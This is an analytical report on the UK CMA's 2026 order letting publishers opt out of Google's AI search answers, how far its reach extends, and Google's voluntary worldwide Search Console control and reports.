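In the final text, the CMA applied the UK limit to readers instead of publishers. The definition of a publisher no longer mentions the UK, and paragraph 2 applies the duties in paragraphs 3 to 8 to AI output shown to people in the UK. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location a person's device reports, so a Londoner on holiday in New York would normally count as a reader in the US.

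Suppose the gardening magazine is British and has an American competitor with its own lawn guide. Both use the new control to withhold their guides from AI answers in Search. Someone then asks Google how to clear weeds:

| | Reader in the UK | Reader in the US |
|---|---|---|
| UK publisher | The order applies. Google must leave the British guide out of the AI answer. | The order does not stop Google from using the British guide in the AI answer. |
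| US publisher | The order applies. Google must leave the American guide out of the AI answer. | The order does not stop Google from using the American guide in the AI answer. |

The two rows have the same outcomes because the publisher's location makes no difference. The order itself obliged Google to offer its controls to publishers in every country, but not to change the AI answers that users outside the UK see. The CMA's August 2026 summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*, accordingly describes a right to keep content out of Google's AI search features "in the UK".

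Paragraph 9, which bans retaliation, is the exception to the limit in paragraph 2. The CMA added the ban because publishers might fear that Google would rank them lower elsewhere if they opted out in the UK. Google may use the British lawn guide in an AI answer in Chicago, but it may not rank the guide lower in Chicago's ordinary results as punishment for the UK opt-out.

Training is harder to divide by country than grounding. When Google grounds an answer, it can check where the reader is and leave out withheld pages only in the UK. But it may use one trained model in many countries. If Google uses that model to answer UK readers, it has to respect the training opt-out, and readers elsewhere will get answers from the same model unless Google builds another for them. The CMA noted that Google-Extended already works globally. It acknowledged that limiting the training control for Search models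 to the UK might add some cost, which it expected to be modest. So the order could affect AI answers abroad through training, although readers there would be unlikely to notice.

The CMA included foreign publishers mainly to keep competition fair. At the roundtable, one participant pointed out that Google could replace a publisher who opted out with a competitor. If only British sites could opt out, Google could write its answer from the American lawn guide without giving that site a choice, and the British magazine might lose readers to it. The CMA said that giving both sites the same choice reduces that risk. It cannot remove the risk, since the American site may be happy to take the traffic. The wide definition also means that Google must credit sources to the same standard wherever they come from.

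The CMA limited the order to users in the UK partly for practical reasons. Google already tracks where its users are, so the CMA expected little or no extra cost from applying the grounding control only in the UK, and it had seen no evidence that Google would need a duplicate model to do so. The limit also fits the purpose of the regime, which the CMA describes as tackling effects on competition that may harm UK businesses and consumers. But British publishers can also lose business through AI answers shown to users in other countries.

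The CMA did not think that excluding overseas users weakened its case for the order much, because UK publishers appear to earn a clear majority of their revenue from UK users. It had also calculated the order's benefits only from content shown in the UK. According to the same decision, the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and the Independent earns about 25% in the United States. Google could go on using both newspapers' journalism in AI answers for overseas readers without offering an opt-out, unless it chose to go further than the order required.

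## June 2026: why Google would extend a UK rule to every country

On 3 June, the day the CMA issued the order, Google announced in a post a Search Console toggle that would let site owners decide whether their sites appear in AI search features and help ground the answers. Google said it would start with "a subset of website owners in the UK" and later offer the toggle to "website owners globally", which the order did not require.

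### What Google promised on 3 June

The worldwide promise took up half of one sentence at the end of the post. Google gave no date, named no countries and set no conditions. It said it was starting with a few sites to allow "thorough testing", but did not say why it would then expand worldwide. Testing only partly explains why Google chose the UK, where it had an order to comply with, since it could have tried the toggle on a small group of sites in any country.

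Google's post did not mention the order that was about to make the toggle compulsory. It attributed the toggle to feedback from publishers and creators and to talks with regulators such as the CMA. The technology site Engadget covered the announcement in *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* (2026) and added news of the order in an update. It wrote that the opt-out "may have come about due to pressure from UK regulators".

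Google also promised new reports in Search Console, first for the UK and then worldwide. They would show how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, which pages appeared, and in which countries. Google said it would not use a site's choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. It promised no new controls over training or individual pages, and it mentioned Google-Extended only as an example of the choices it already offered.

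Google had not announced a worldwide opt-out before June. When it wrote in March that it was developing an opt-out, it discussed how new rules could "best serve the British public" and did not mention other countries. It may have already decided on a worldwide release by then.

### Site owners everywhere and readers everywhere

Google used "globally" to describe where site owners are, rather than where readers are. The order already required Google to offer an opt-out to site owners in every country by 3 December 2026, so an American gardening site was going to get some kind of toggle whatever Google decided.

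Google could have limited the toggle to readers in the UK, so that it removed the American site's lawn guide from AI answers in Leeds but left it in AI answers in Chicago. Instead, Google described a toggle with no such limit, which would control whether a site appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. If those words have their ordinary meaning, a site that opted out would disappear from AI answers for every reader.

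Google's promise to extend the opt-out beyond the UK was voluntary, and British sites could benefit from it too. The order gives the Guardian no right to keep its journalism out of AI answers in New York, but Google's toggle would let it do so.

The voluntary part also covered far more readers. The UK has about 69 million people, so even if all of them used AI Overviews, they would make up less than 3% of the feature's 2.5 billion monthly users.

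The technology news site The Next Web wrote in *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results* that a British regulator's decision "could reset the terms" on which AI summarises the web everywhere. The decision could have that effect only because Google chose to offer the opt-out worldwide.

### Google's reasons to keep the change in the UK

Google had good reasons to limit the toggle to UK readers. Its AI answers depend on other people's pages, and Google told the CMA in February that opt-outs affect its ability to show AI Overviews and AI Mode. A UK-only toggle would have confined that problem to a small share of its audience. It would also have limited the bargaining power the CMA wanted publishers to gain, since a newspaper that can withdraw from AI answers only in the UK has less to sell than one that can withdraw everywhere.

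No court or regulator had ordered Google to offer an opt-out in the United States, where Judge Mehta had refused to require one nine months earlier. Google had also argued during the UK consultation that the CMA's rules should apply only in the UK. For example, it opposed splitting Google-Extended into separate controls partly because this would mean changing a worldwide setting, which it called "inherently extra-territorial and disproportionate".

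Google's record under EU law also suggested that it would limit the opt-out to the UK. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for a handful of very large platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. *Selective confusion* (Picht, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025) used transparency reports, contracts and informal communications to examine how far these companies apply the Act's rules outside the EU. It found that Google, Apple and Booking mostly keep their changes within the EU or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), while Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance extend some of theirs, notably to Switzerland.

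Google did not contradict itself by resisting a worldwide duty and then offering a worldwide toggle. If the order had covered readers everywhere, the CMA could have investigated and fined Google over an AI answer in Chicago. Because Google volunteered the toggle outside the UK, it can change or withdraw it there without breaching the duty to offer a grounding control. Google has not given this as its reason, but its conduct fits a company that was willing to run one product worldwide and wanted to answer to a regulator for only part of it.

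### Reasons to go further, and the evidence for them

The CMA's final decision contains the clearest official suggestion of a motive. It noted that Google might choose to comply more broadly, which could reduce the need for separate models or systems in the UK and their associated costs. The CMA raised this as a possibility and did not attribute it to Google. For grounding, the saving would be small, because the CMA thought Google could cheaply limit the control to UK users.

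Google has complained about the cost of national differences in other areas. In its February response, it welcomed the CMA's plan to align UK rules on data portability (letting people move their data to another service) with the EU's, and repeated the CMA's view that misalignment would "materially increase costs". It also warned that unusual UK rules for choosing a search engine on Android could force phone makers to make UK-specific devices. But in the same document it offered to build a feature letting rival search services prompt UK users to set them as their default, so it evidently accepts UK-only features when the alternative is worse for it.

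A UK-only toggle would have been hard to explain, a problem the CMA did not discuss. In February Google told the CMA that publishers could check whether its controls worked by entering prompts related to their own content and looking at the results. If the owner of the American gardening site switched off AI features with a UK-only toggle and then searched from Chicago for advice on weeds, she would still find her lawn guide in the AI answer and might reasonably conclude that the toggle was broken. Google would have had to explain the limit to site owners all over the world, most of whom have few British readers. This is an inference from how the toggle would work, and no one has published an estimate of the problem's size.

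The design of Google's earlier controls is better documented. Google-Extended already applied worldwide, and site owners use robots.txt and nosnippet without specifying readers' countries. In June Google described the toggle as building on snippet controls and Google-Extended. It did not say that this was why the toggle would be worldwide, but a control that varied with the reader's location would have departed from its usual practice with site owners. This also helps explain why Google's record under the Digital Markets Act is a poor guide to this decision, since many of the Act's duties concern what people see on their phones and screens, which Google is used to varying by country.

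The EU may have mattered as much as the UK. The European Commission was already investigating Google's use of publishers' content. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked publishers for their views on the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. The questionnaire shows that the opt-out became relevant to the EU case, but not that Google designed it with the case in mind. If Google expected a similar demand from the EU, it had little reason to build a UK-only version, because it would soon have had to extend the opt-out to about 450 million more people. However, EU pressure is a weaker explanation for offering the opt-out in the US than in Europe.

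Google may also have wanted to establish its own design before other regulators chose a different one. The CMA had rejected crawler separation, which Google considered extreme, and had not required payment to publishers. A regulator elsewhere considering either remedy would now have to explain why a working toggle was not enough. No published document shows Google reasoning this way. The motive is plausible mainly because Google had already told the CMA it was worried about building controls to one standard while the industry settled on another.

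Google's relations with publishers are another reason, which it partly acknowledged by citing their feedback. Engadget described publishers' growing resentment of Google, citing Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. Lynch said he had told his teams to "assume there's no search" when they planned for page views and revenue. He later clarified that he expected Google to supply a single-digit percentage of the company's traffic. A publisher that expects so little traffic from Google has less to lose by blocking Googlebot, which would also remove its pages from ordinary results. A worldwide toggle lets such publishers protest in a way that does Google less harm, because their pages stay in those results.

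Google may also have expected few sites to opt out. It warned in its post that sites that did so would receive no traffic or impressions from AI features, and it could still use their competitors' pages to write answers. The CMA did not expect opt-outs to do much harm to the quality of Google's models, because Google has a large index and can pay for content. If Google agreed, it may have thought it had little to lose by offering the opt-out worldwide. Google has not published a forecast of how many sites would use it.

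No published document ranks these motives. The most convincing explanation is that Google's existing controls were designed to work worldwide and that it might face similar demands in Europe, so a UK-only toggle would have been unusual and probably temporary. Engineering cost seems a weaker motive, because the saving on grounding would have been small.

### The Brussels effect

Companies often apply one jurisdiction's rules in places that do not require them. The best-known name for this pattern comes from *The Brussels Effect* (2012) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* covers how EU standards for food, chemicals, privacy and competition influence products in many other countries.

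A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules there. If keeping a second, laxer version of its product for other countries costs more than it is worth, the company may follow the EU rule everywhere. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, stressed that companies rarely welcome such rules but adjust because losing the market would be worse. She built on earlier work about the "California effect", in which manufacturers that had to meet California's strict environmental standards applied them to everything they made for the United States.

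Bradford distinguishes two ways a rule can spread. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, companies extend the rule to other countries themselves, and foreign laws stay the same. In the *de jure* effect, foreign governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows the strict rule has a reason to lobby its own government to impose it on competitors that do not.

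Google's promise extended the UK rule *de facto*, since no other government had to act. It is less clear whether Google would lobby for or against similar laws elsewhere. It had complained that some of the proposed UK duties would bind it but none of its competitors, which would give it a reason to want the same rules for Microsoft and OpenAI. It could also tell other governments that a law is unnecessary because their publishers can already use its toggle. Where Google has most of the search market, arguing against a law would probably serve it better.

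*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the *de facto* effect as a decision tree. The EU adopts a rule that is stricter than those elsewhere, at least in some respects. A company then decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to offer two versions of its product or use the compliant version outside the EU too. The same sequence applies to the UK order. Google stayed in the UK and then had to choose between offering the opt-out only there and offering it worldwide.

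In an interview about her research, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, named five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this kind of influence:

1. **Market size.** Its consumer market is large enough that companies cannot afford to leave.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** It has institutions that can turn its market power into rules and enforce them.
3. **Political will.** It chooses to adopt strict rules.
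4. **Inelastic targets.** It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Capital can move to another country if the rules become too burdensome.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies decide that following one standard everywhere serves them better than taking advantage of laxer rules elsewhere.

Bradford argued that only the EU met all five, though she allowed that other jurisdictions could come to do so.

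### How well the UK order fits

The UK's market is modest by Bradford's standard, with less than a sixth of the EU's population. UK firms spend more than £10 billion (about $13 billion) a year on Google's search advertising. That is roughly 6% or 7% of the $198 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported from Search and related services for 2024.

However, a company has reason to stay in a market as long as it earns more there than it loses by following the rule. A medium-sized market can therefore be big enough for an inexpensive rule, even if it would be too small for a costly one. Google was unlikely to give up $13 billion a year to avoid building a toggle it had called achievable. It could in theory have switched off AI Overviews and AI Mode in the UK and kept ordinary search, but it was rebuilding Search around these features and faced competition from AI assistants.

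The UK's regulatory capacity also partly makes up for its limited size. The CMA can write rules for a single company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so the limit depends on the company's size rather than the UK's. For Alphabet in 2024, the maximum would have been about $35 billion, more than twice what UK firms spend on Google's search advertising in a year. The CMA would be unlikely to impose a fine that large.

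On political will, the order counts as strict under the theory because it demanded something that other jurisdictions did not. The CMA called it a "world-first requirement", according to The Next Web. The order was milder than many publishers wanted, which may have helped it spread. Had it required crawler separation, Google would have had far more reason to confine the change to the UK, if it could.

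The target is inelastic because the order applies to searches made in the UK. Google cannot avoid it by moving its engineers, servers or legal headquarters.

Non-divisibility is the condition that the opt-out fits least well, and Bradford says it is the one her theory relies on most. One of the several forms she describes is technical, and arises when a company cannot easily separate its product by country. This applies to training, where one model may serve many countries, but not to grounding, which Google can vary with the reader's location.

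One jurisdiction's decision sometimes has to cover a whole company for legal reasons. Bradford's example is a global merger, which companies cannot complete in some countries and abandon in others. The UK order was different because it applied only to UK readers. A company may also apply one rule everywhere to save money by producing a single version, but those savings were small for grounding.

Bradford also describes companies that could separate their products but choose not to for the sake of their reputation. Some would look bad if they seemed to take less care of one group of consumers than of Europeans. This comes closest to Google's position, with publishers in place of consumers. If Google had limited the toggle's effect to UK readers, every American newspaper that opened Search Console would have seen a setting that protected its work from use in AI answers for British readers but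 not for American ones. By including foreign publishers in the order, the CMA may have made a local version embarrassing to operate. There is no direct evidence that Google reasoned this way.

The theory therefore better explains why Google complied in the UK than why it offered the opt-out worldwide. Also, if Google built a worldwide toggle because it expected the EU to ask for one, part of what looks like the UK's influence over the world market was the EU's.

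### Four comparisons

Google had extended a UK competition measure worldwide before. In January 2021 the CMA began investigating the Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to end support for third-party cookies in its Chrome browser and offer advertisers replacement tools. These cookies are small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser on different websites. The CMA was concerned that the plan would strengthen Google's own advertising business. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google to develop the tools under CMA supervision, to avoid favouring its own business, and to keep the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns were resolved. Google said it would apply the commitments globally.

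Limiting the commitments to the UK would have made little sense, because advertisers and websites in many countries would have depended on the same Chrome tools. Google could hardly have designed those tools to be neutral in the UK and to favour itself elsewhere. Google later abandoned its plan to remove the cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. Publishers and advertisers abroad had benefited from the CMA's supervision but had no say in when it ended.

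Apple did the opposite with its App Store. To comply with the Digital Markets Act, it began in March 2024 to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from alternative stores, and it gave developers there new payment options. It determines eligibility by checking a user's location and the country of their Apple account. Brookings' *Road testing Big Tech regulation in Europe* (2024) noted that Apple's new billing policy for developers applied only in the EU, and suggested that other companies might prefer to avoid the cost of fragmenting their services. Apple had a strong reason to accept that cost because it earns commission on sales through its store. It also argued that alternative stores would expose users to greater security risks. Apple made similar changes in Japan in December 2025, when that country's smartphone software law took effect.

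Apple has not treated all EU rules this way. It moved new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before an EU law required the port on new phones sold there. Making two versions of the same phone would have complicated manufacturing, and Apple had no comparable commission income to protect in other countries.

Meta responded to Canada's Online News Act by removing news from its platforms there. The Act, which became law in June 2023, was meant to make the largest platforms negotiate payments to news organisations whose work they carried. On 1 August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for people in Canada, but not elsewhere. Canadian users were no more able to move than British ones, but the law applied only to platforms that made news available, and Meta decided that doing without news was easier than paying for it. Google had also threatened to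 remove Canadian news links, but in November 2023 it agreed instead to pay C$100 million a year under an arrangement that covered only Canada.

### What makes a rule spread

The cases differ in how easily the company could keep the change local and in what it would have lost by extending it:

| Rule | Could the company keep the change local? | Main loss from extending it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
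| UK commitments on the Privacy Sandbox | With great difficulty | Freedom to favour its own advertising business | Applied them worldwide |
| EU charging-port rule | Yes, with two phone designs | Little continuing revenue | Changed phones worldwide |
| EU rules on app stores | Yes, by account and location | Commission and control over apps | Kept the changes in the EU |
| Canadian payments for news | Yes, by location | Payments to publishers in each country | Meta blocked news in Canada; Google agreed to pay there |
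| UK opt-out from grounding | Yes, by location | Some content for AI answers, and bargaining power | Google promised it worldwide |

Google can identify a reader's location as easily as Apple or Meta can, so it could have limited the opt-out to the UK. The difference between the companies' decisions lies more in what each stood to lose. Payments to news organisations grow with every country that receives them, and so would Apple's lost commission. Most of the work on an opt-out toggle, however, is done once. When Google extends the toggle to another country, it loses only the content that sites there withdraw, and it may have expected that loss to be small.

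The opt-out could prove more expensive for Google than it looked in June. If many large publishers opted out together, Google would lose material for its answers in every country and might have to pay some of them to return. It would then have a reason to limit the opt-out to the UK, much as Apple limits its app-store changes to the EU, and the UK order would not prevent it from doing so.

The comparison also suggests that Google would probably limit compulsory payments to the UK if the CMA's possible further work on a fair exchange of value led to them. Google would have the same reason to do so as it had to confine its Canadian payments to Canada, and publishers elsewhere would probably need laws of their own.

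## June to December 2026: the worldwide release and how it compares with the UK order

Google kept its June promise of a worldwide release within three months. By early December 2026, site owners in every country could use the same opt-out control and see the same kinds of figures about their pages in AI answers. Google had not announced a separate version for the UK.

### From a UK test to every site

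Google gave the control to a small group of UK site owners on 3 June. Search Engine Roundtable reported that it seemed to appear only for .co.uk sites at first. Owners could review and change the setting without affecting their sites until 17 June, when Google began acting on their choices.

Over the summer, site owners in the US and other countries reported seeing the control, including for some .com sites, according to the marketing agency Herdl. In late July, Google's help page still described a test with "a subset of website owners".

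Google released the opt-out control worldwide on 31 August. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted a note in which Google said it had extended the control "to all websites worldwide". The UK order would have let Google wait until 3 December.

In early October, Google added a warning to the settings page that tells the owner of a whole site when part of the site has a different setting (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). Large sites need this because different people may manage different sections.

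### How the control works

The control is in Search Console under Settings. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for it, describes three choices:

- Include: Google may link to the site in AI search features and use its pages to ground answers. This is the default.
- Exclude: Google does neither, and the site gets no impressions or visits from these features.
- Inherit: part of a site follows the setting of the larger part it belongs to.

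A site stays in AI answers unless its owner changes the default setting. Excluding a site removes its links as well as its text from those answers, so a publisher cannot stop Google from summarising an article and still keep a link there.

A Search Console property can cover everything under a domain name or only the addresses that begin in a certain way, such as those in one folder. The property's owner chooses its setting, so a publisher that has never used Search Console has to register there first. It can add a robots.txt rule or a nosnippet tag on its own site without registering.

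The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews that appear in Discover, Google's feed of articles for phones. In July, Google told website owners that it expected to update its list of covered features as Search developed. The CMA expects a general test, and a list can cover the same features as that test only if Google updates it with every launch.

The control does not affect AI training. Google directs site owners to Google-Extended to opt out of that, so a publisher needs both settings to keep its work out of AI answers in Search and out of the training of the models that generate them.

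Google may still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. The order allows this because it covers the models that generate AI answers, but not every model Google uses to run Search. Publishers cannot easily tell how Google separates the models that are covered from those that are not.

The control also does not override a business's choices in Google Ads or in Merchant Center, the service shops use to send Google their product information. A garden centre that excludes its website might still find its products in an AI answer if it lists them through Merchant Center. Google warns site owners that material from other sites "may appear similar to yours", so excluding a page does not remove its subject from AI answers.

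A change usually takes effect within one or two days, although some content may take longer to disappear because Google keeps temporary copies in several systems. The new setting works much faster than the older page tags, probably because Google can apply it without crawling the site again.

### Opting out one folder of a site

Suppose the gardening magazine keeps its lawn guide and its page on toxic weedkillers in a folder called /guides/, and its list of garden shows in /events/. It wants to remove the guides from AI answers but keep the list of shows available for them.

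1. The magazine's domain is already a property in Search Console, with the default setting of "include". Both folders follow it.
2. The magazine registers /guides/ as a property of its own. The new property starts on "inherit", so nothing changes yet.
3. The magazine opens the settings for /guides/ and chooses "exclude", which applies to everything in the folder.
4. A day or two later, Google stops using the lawn guide and the weedkiller page in AI answers. Both pages keep their ordinary listings, including their snippets.
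5. The list of shows still follows the domain's setting, so Google can continue to link to it in AI answers.

A property on "inherit" follows the closest larger property that has its own setting. If the magazine later registers /guides/beginners/, that folder will follow /guides/ and start out excluded, though the magazine can still choose "include" for it. If the magazine switches the whole domain to "exclude" and then back to "include", /guides/ will stay excluded throughout, because its own setting takes priority.

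The magazine also has to register the right version of its address. The setting on a property for addresses that begin with "https" and "www" does not apply to the same pages without "www" or with "http". If readers can reach the guides through several versions, excluding one may leave the others available. A setting for the whole domain covers every version.

Inheritance can cause disagreements on larger sites. A newspaper's head office might exclude the whole domain while its recipe team includes the recipe folder to attract more readers. Since October, head office would see a notification, but Google has not described any way for head office to lock the setting for the whole site.

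The magazine could not use this method to withdraw the weedkiller page while keeping the lawn guide in AI answers, because Google's instructions cover domains, subdomains and folders but not individual pages. The magazine could move the weedkiller page to its own folder, but this would change the page's address.

### Which countries' AI answers an opt-out affects

Google does not explicitly state in its documentation whether an opt-out applies to AI answers in every country. The help page names no countries, and the 31 August note covers which websites have the control, not where their readers are. The later help page changes that the trade press reported do not address this either.

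The wording nevertheless suggests a worldwide effect. Google tells owners who exclude a site that they "won't receive any traffic or impressions from these features". If the control worked only in the UK, an excluded American site would still get both from US readers, and the statement would be false. Google also describes the control's other limits in some detail, so it would probably have mentioned one that made the control nearly useless to most of the world's site owners.

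Site owners can check whether the opt-out applies worldwide, because Search Console breaks down AI impressions by country. The American site could choose "exclude", wait a week, and see whether its US impressions fell to zero along with its UK ones. If only the UK figure fell, the opt-out would apply only in the UK. Until Google states the scope or publishers report the results of such tests, a worldwide effect is the best reading of the documentation but remains unconfirmed.

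### The reports in Search Console

Google released two reports alongside the control, one for AI features in Search and one for those in Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), the reports at first showed owners the impressions, pages and countries that Google had promised, as well as figures by date and, in the Search report, by device type.

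The figures in the reports start on 18 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable. AI Overviews had been available in the UK for about 20 months, so publishers cannot use the reports to compare their traffic before and after it launched. When Google released the reports worldwide in August, Schwartz suggested that site owners who still could not see one might have too little data. The order makes no exception for small publishers, so a plumber whose site gets few impressions could reasonably ask for the figures.

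The most important missing metric was clicks. The gardening magazine could see that its lawn guide had appeared in 10,000 AI answers, but not whether anyone had visited as a result. Google said in June that it would add more metrics over time, but on 2 November it still had no news about click reporting, according to Southern (2026), *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, in Search Engine Journal.

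Google began adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, two days before the UK deadline. Google said that "sites globally" could see them (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

Google also announced two additions beyond the figures the CMA has listed. One groups by topic the searches in which a site appeared, because Google says that showing individual queries could compromise users' privacy. The other shows impression share. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that both were still to come on 1 December.

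Google reported with the new data that half of the sites appearing in its AI search features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half therefore have the same rate or a lower one. A higher rate can still mean few visits. For example, a site that gets 2,000 clicks from 100,000 impressions in Search overall has a rate of 2%. If 5,000 of those impressions are in AI features and lead to 150 of those clicks, the AI rate is 3%, but AI features supply only 7.5% of the site's clicks from Search.

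An early independent check by Wilson-Beales (2026), *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, was less encouraging. Most of the sites he examined, many of them publishers, had a lower click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall. AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates fell on most. In Discover, AI features made up a large part of many publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks.

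His sites were not a representative sample, as he acknowledged, so his results do not disprove Google's figure, but they show why publishers wanted clicks as well as impressions. On the sites he examined, only impressions were rising, and the version of the reports that Google ran from June to November would not have shown clicks.

Wilson-Beales also found that Google's help pages do not say whether the reports count clicks on Top Stories as clicks from AI features. Top Stories is a row of news headlines that Google has long shown in ordinary results and that also appears in some AI Overviews. If the reports do count those clicks, a newspaper might think that readers were following the sources of AI summaries when they were clicking on headlines.

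This could matter for compliance because the CMA expects Google to separate figures for AI features completely from those for ordinary results and other search features. A Top Stories row inside an AI Overview could belong to either category, and the CMA's notes do not mention this case.

Publishers also have to read the figures in Search Console or export them by hand, because Google has not added them to the API that lets other software collect Search Console data automatically. The CMA asked only for a commonly accessible platform and named Search Console as an example, so the lack of API access is inconvenient but probably not a breach.

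### What changed on 3 December

Publishers saw little change in Search Console when the order's main duties took effect on 3 December, because Google had already released the control and started to add click data. The main change was that Google could no longer withdraw the control in the UK without breaching the order. If it did, the CMA could take action and publishers could sue.

Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have commented publicly about the deadline on the day. The CMA had earlier told a parliamentary committee that it would watch whether the order gave publishers "meaningful control" and helped them negotiate with Google. It also repeated that it was ready to work on payment for content if needed.

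Google also updated its documentation around the deadline to explain how AI search picks pages, according to *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026), a review of the week's news published on 5 December. This is relevant to the order's duty to explain, under which the CMA expects Google to describe how it decides which sources to credit.

The timing suggests that the order determined when publishers got their click figures. Google had gone almost six months without providing them and had nothing to announce a month before the deadline, but it released them two days before the deadline. Its stated reason was that it wanted to help websites adapt to how people now search. Competition from Microsoft, which had reported citations in AI answers to Bing Webmaster Tools users since February, may help explain why Google offered reports at all, but it does not explain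 when Google added clicks.

As with the opt-out, Google went further than the order by not limiting the new figures to UK readers.

Google's first compliance report, due on 3 January 2027, could provide better evidence about cause. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to distinguish changes it made during the reporting period from practices it already had. The public may not see that distinction, because the CMA has not yet decided what Google must publish.

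### Which parts are binding

The table compares the order's duties with what Google provided in early December 2026. "Binding" means the order requires the measure, "voluntary" means Google provides it though the order does not require it, and "absent" means Google does not appear to provide it. The last two columns depend on where the searcher is and apply equally to British and foreign publishers.

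| Duty | What Google provides | For searches in the UK | For searches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out for a whole site | The control in Search Console | Binding | Voluntary |
| Opt-out for a directory | The same control, set for one folder | Binding | Voluntary |
| Opt-out for a single page | No documented setting | Absent; binding from 3 March 2027 | Absent |
| Opt-out from training and fine-tuning | Google-Extended | Binding | Voluntary |
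| Impressions | Search Console reports | Binding | Voluntary |
| Clicks and click-through rate | Search Console reports, from 1 December | Binding | Voluntary |
| Labels for visits from AI features | None announced | Absent, though the CMA expects a way to identify these visits | Absent |
| Attribution | Links in AI answers | Binding | Voluntary |
| Protection from retaliation | A promise not to use the opt-out as a ranking signal | Binding | Binding |

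The UK order is binding, but Google may not have fully complied with it. Google described the click data as starting to roll out on 1 December, so some UK publishers may not have had it when the duty took effect.

The clearest gap is the lack of referral labels. The gardening magazine can now see that its lawn guide received 150 clicks from AI features in a month, but it still cannot identify those visits in its own analytics, which the CMA expects it to be able to do.

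This gap does not automatically put Google in breach. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engage with a publisher's content, but the expectation about identifying clicks appears only in the accompanying notes. Google could argue that click totals by page and date are detailed enough. That argument would be weak, because the CMA wanted publishers to be able to assess what visitors do after they arrive, and totals don't show this.

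Page-level control is missing because Google's nine months to build it have not ended. Google has not said whether it will offer this control worldwide when it introduces it in the UK. A worldwide release is likely because Google extended both the directory-level control and the click data to every country, but its 3 June promise covered only the toggle and the reports.

Google offers both opt-outs voluntarily outside the UK, but it is less free to ignore the training opt-out there than the grounding opt-out, because it might have to train and run a second model to do so.

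On attribution, Google can cite changes it described on 3 June. It said it had put more links directly within AI answers, added previews of the linked websites, and started to mark links from publications to which a user subscribes. It presented these as general improvements to Search. The order's attribution standard is loose enough that the changes may largely meet it, but they show only that sources are easier to reach, not that Google credits the right ones.

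Protection from retaliation is binding everywhere because paragraph 9 is not limited to UK readers. An American site therefore has this protection in Chicago, even though Google offers the opt-out from AI answers there voluntarily.

The ban on retaliation applies only to search results outside AI features, so it may not protect a publisher's place in Top Stories. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) noted that by August Google was placing Top Stories inside some AI Overviews. Wilson-Beales cited reports, which Google had not confirmed, that publishers who opt out could lose their place in those rows of headlines. If Google moves a row into an AI Overview, a newspaper that opts out could lose a placement it used to have in ordinary results, and Google could say it was carrying out the newspaper's choice.

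The CMA would have grounds to question that answer. The order also forbids Google from trying to stop publishers using the controls, and the CMA expects Google not to undermine their effectiveness. A newspaper might feel unable to opt out if doing so meant losing valuable headline placements. But Google could reply that it moved the headlines to improve the page for readers, and the CMA would have to decide whether that was its purpose.

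### What Google can still change outside the UK

Google could limit the control to UK readers at any time without breaching the UK order. A lawn guide from an American site that had opted out would then return to AI answers in Chicago but stay out of those in Leeds. Google could also stop reporting impressions and clicks from readers outside the UK. The order sets no notice period for either change, and Google has not publicly committed to keeping the worldwide version.

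Google could not take the control away from American site owners entirely, because the UK order entitles them to an opt-out that works in the UK. If Google withdrew the voluntary part, they would still see a setting in Search Console, but it would have much less effect.

Google could also let the worldwide control lose value gradually. In the UK, Google has to extend its controls as its AI services change, but elsewhere it could launch a new kind of AI answer without adding it to the features the control covers. Pages from a site that had opted out in 2026 might then appear in the new feature in the US, even though Google had never changed or withdrawn the original control.

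Other laws could restrict Google in some countries, and site owners would probably notice and object if their pages reappeared in AI answers.

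## What the worldwide control gives publishers outside the United Kingdom

A publisher in the United States or India can now keep its pages out of Google's AI answers, apparently for readers everywhere, without giving up its ordinary search listings. If it opts out, it loses the visits it gets from links inside AI answers. It may regain some ordinary visits, but only if Google stops using AI to answer the relevant searches or gives weaker answers that leave readers wanting more. Google can often write much the same answer from other sites. An opinion piece in Search Engine Land, a trade news site, argued that if Expedia, for example, opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company.

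### How many visits AI answers take

The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a preliminary draft reporting a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in the US. In January 2026 the participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, it also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the rest to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

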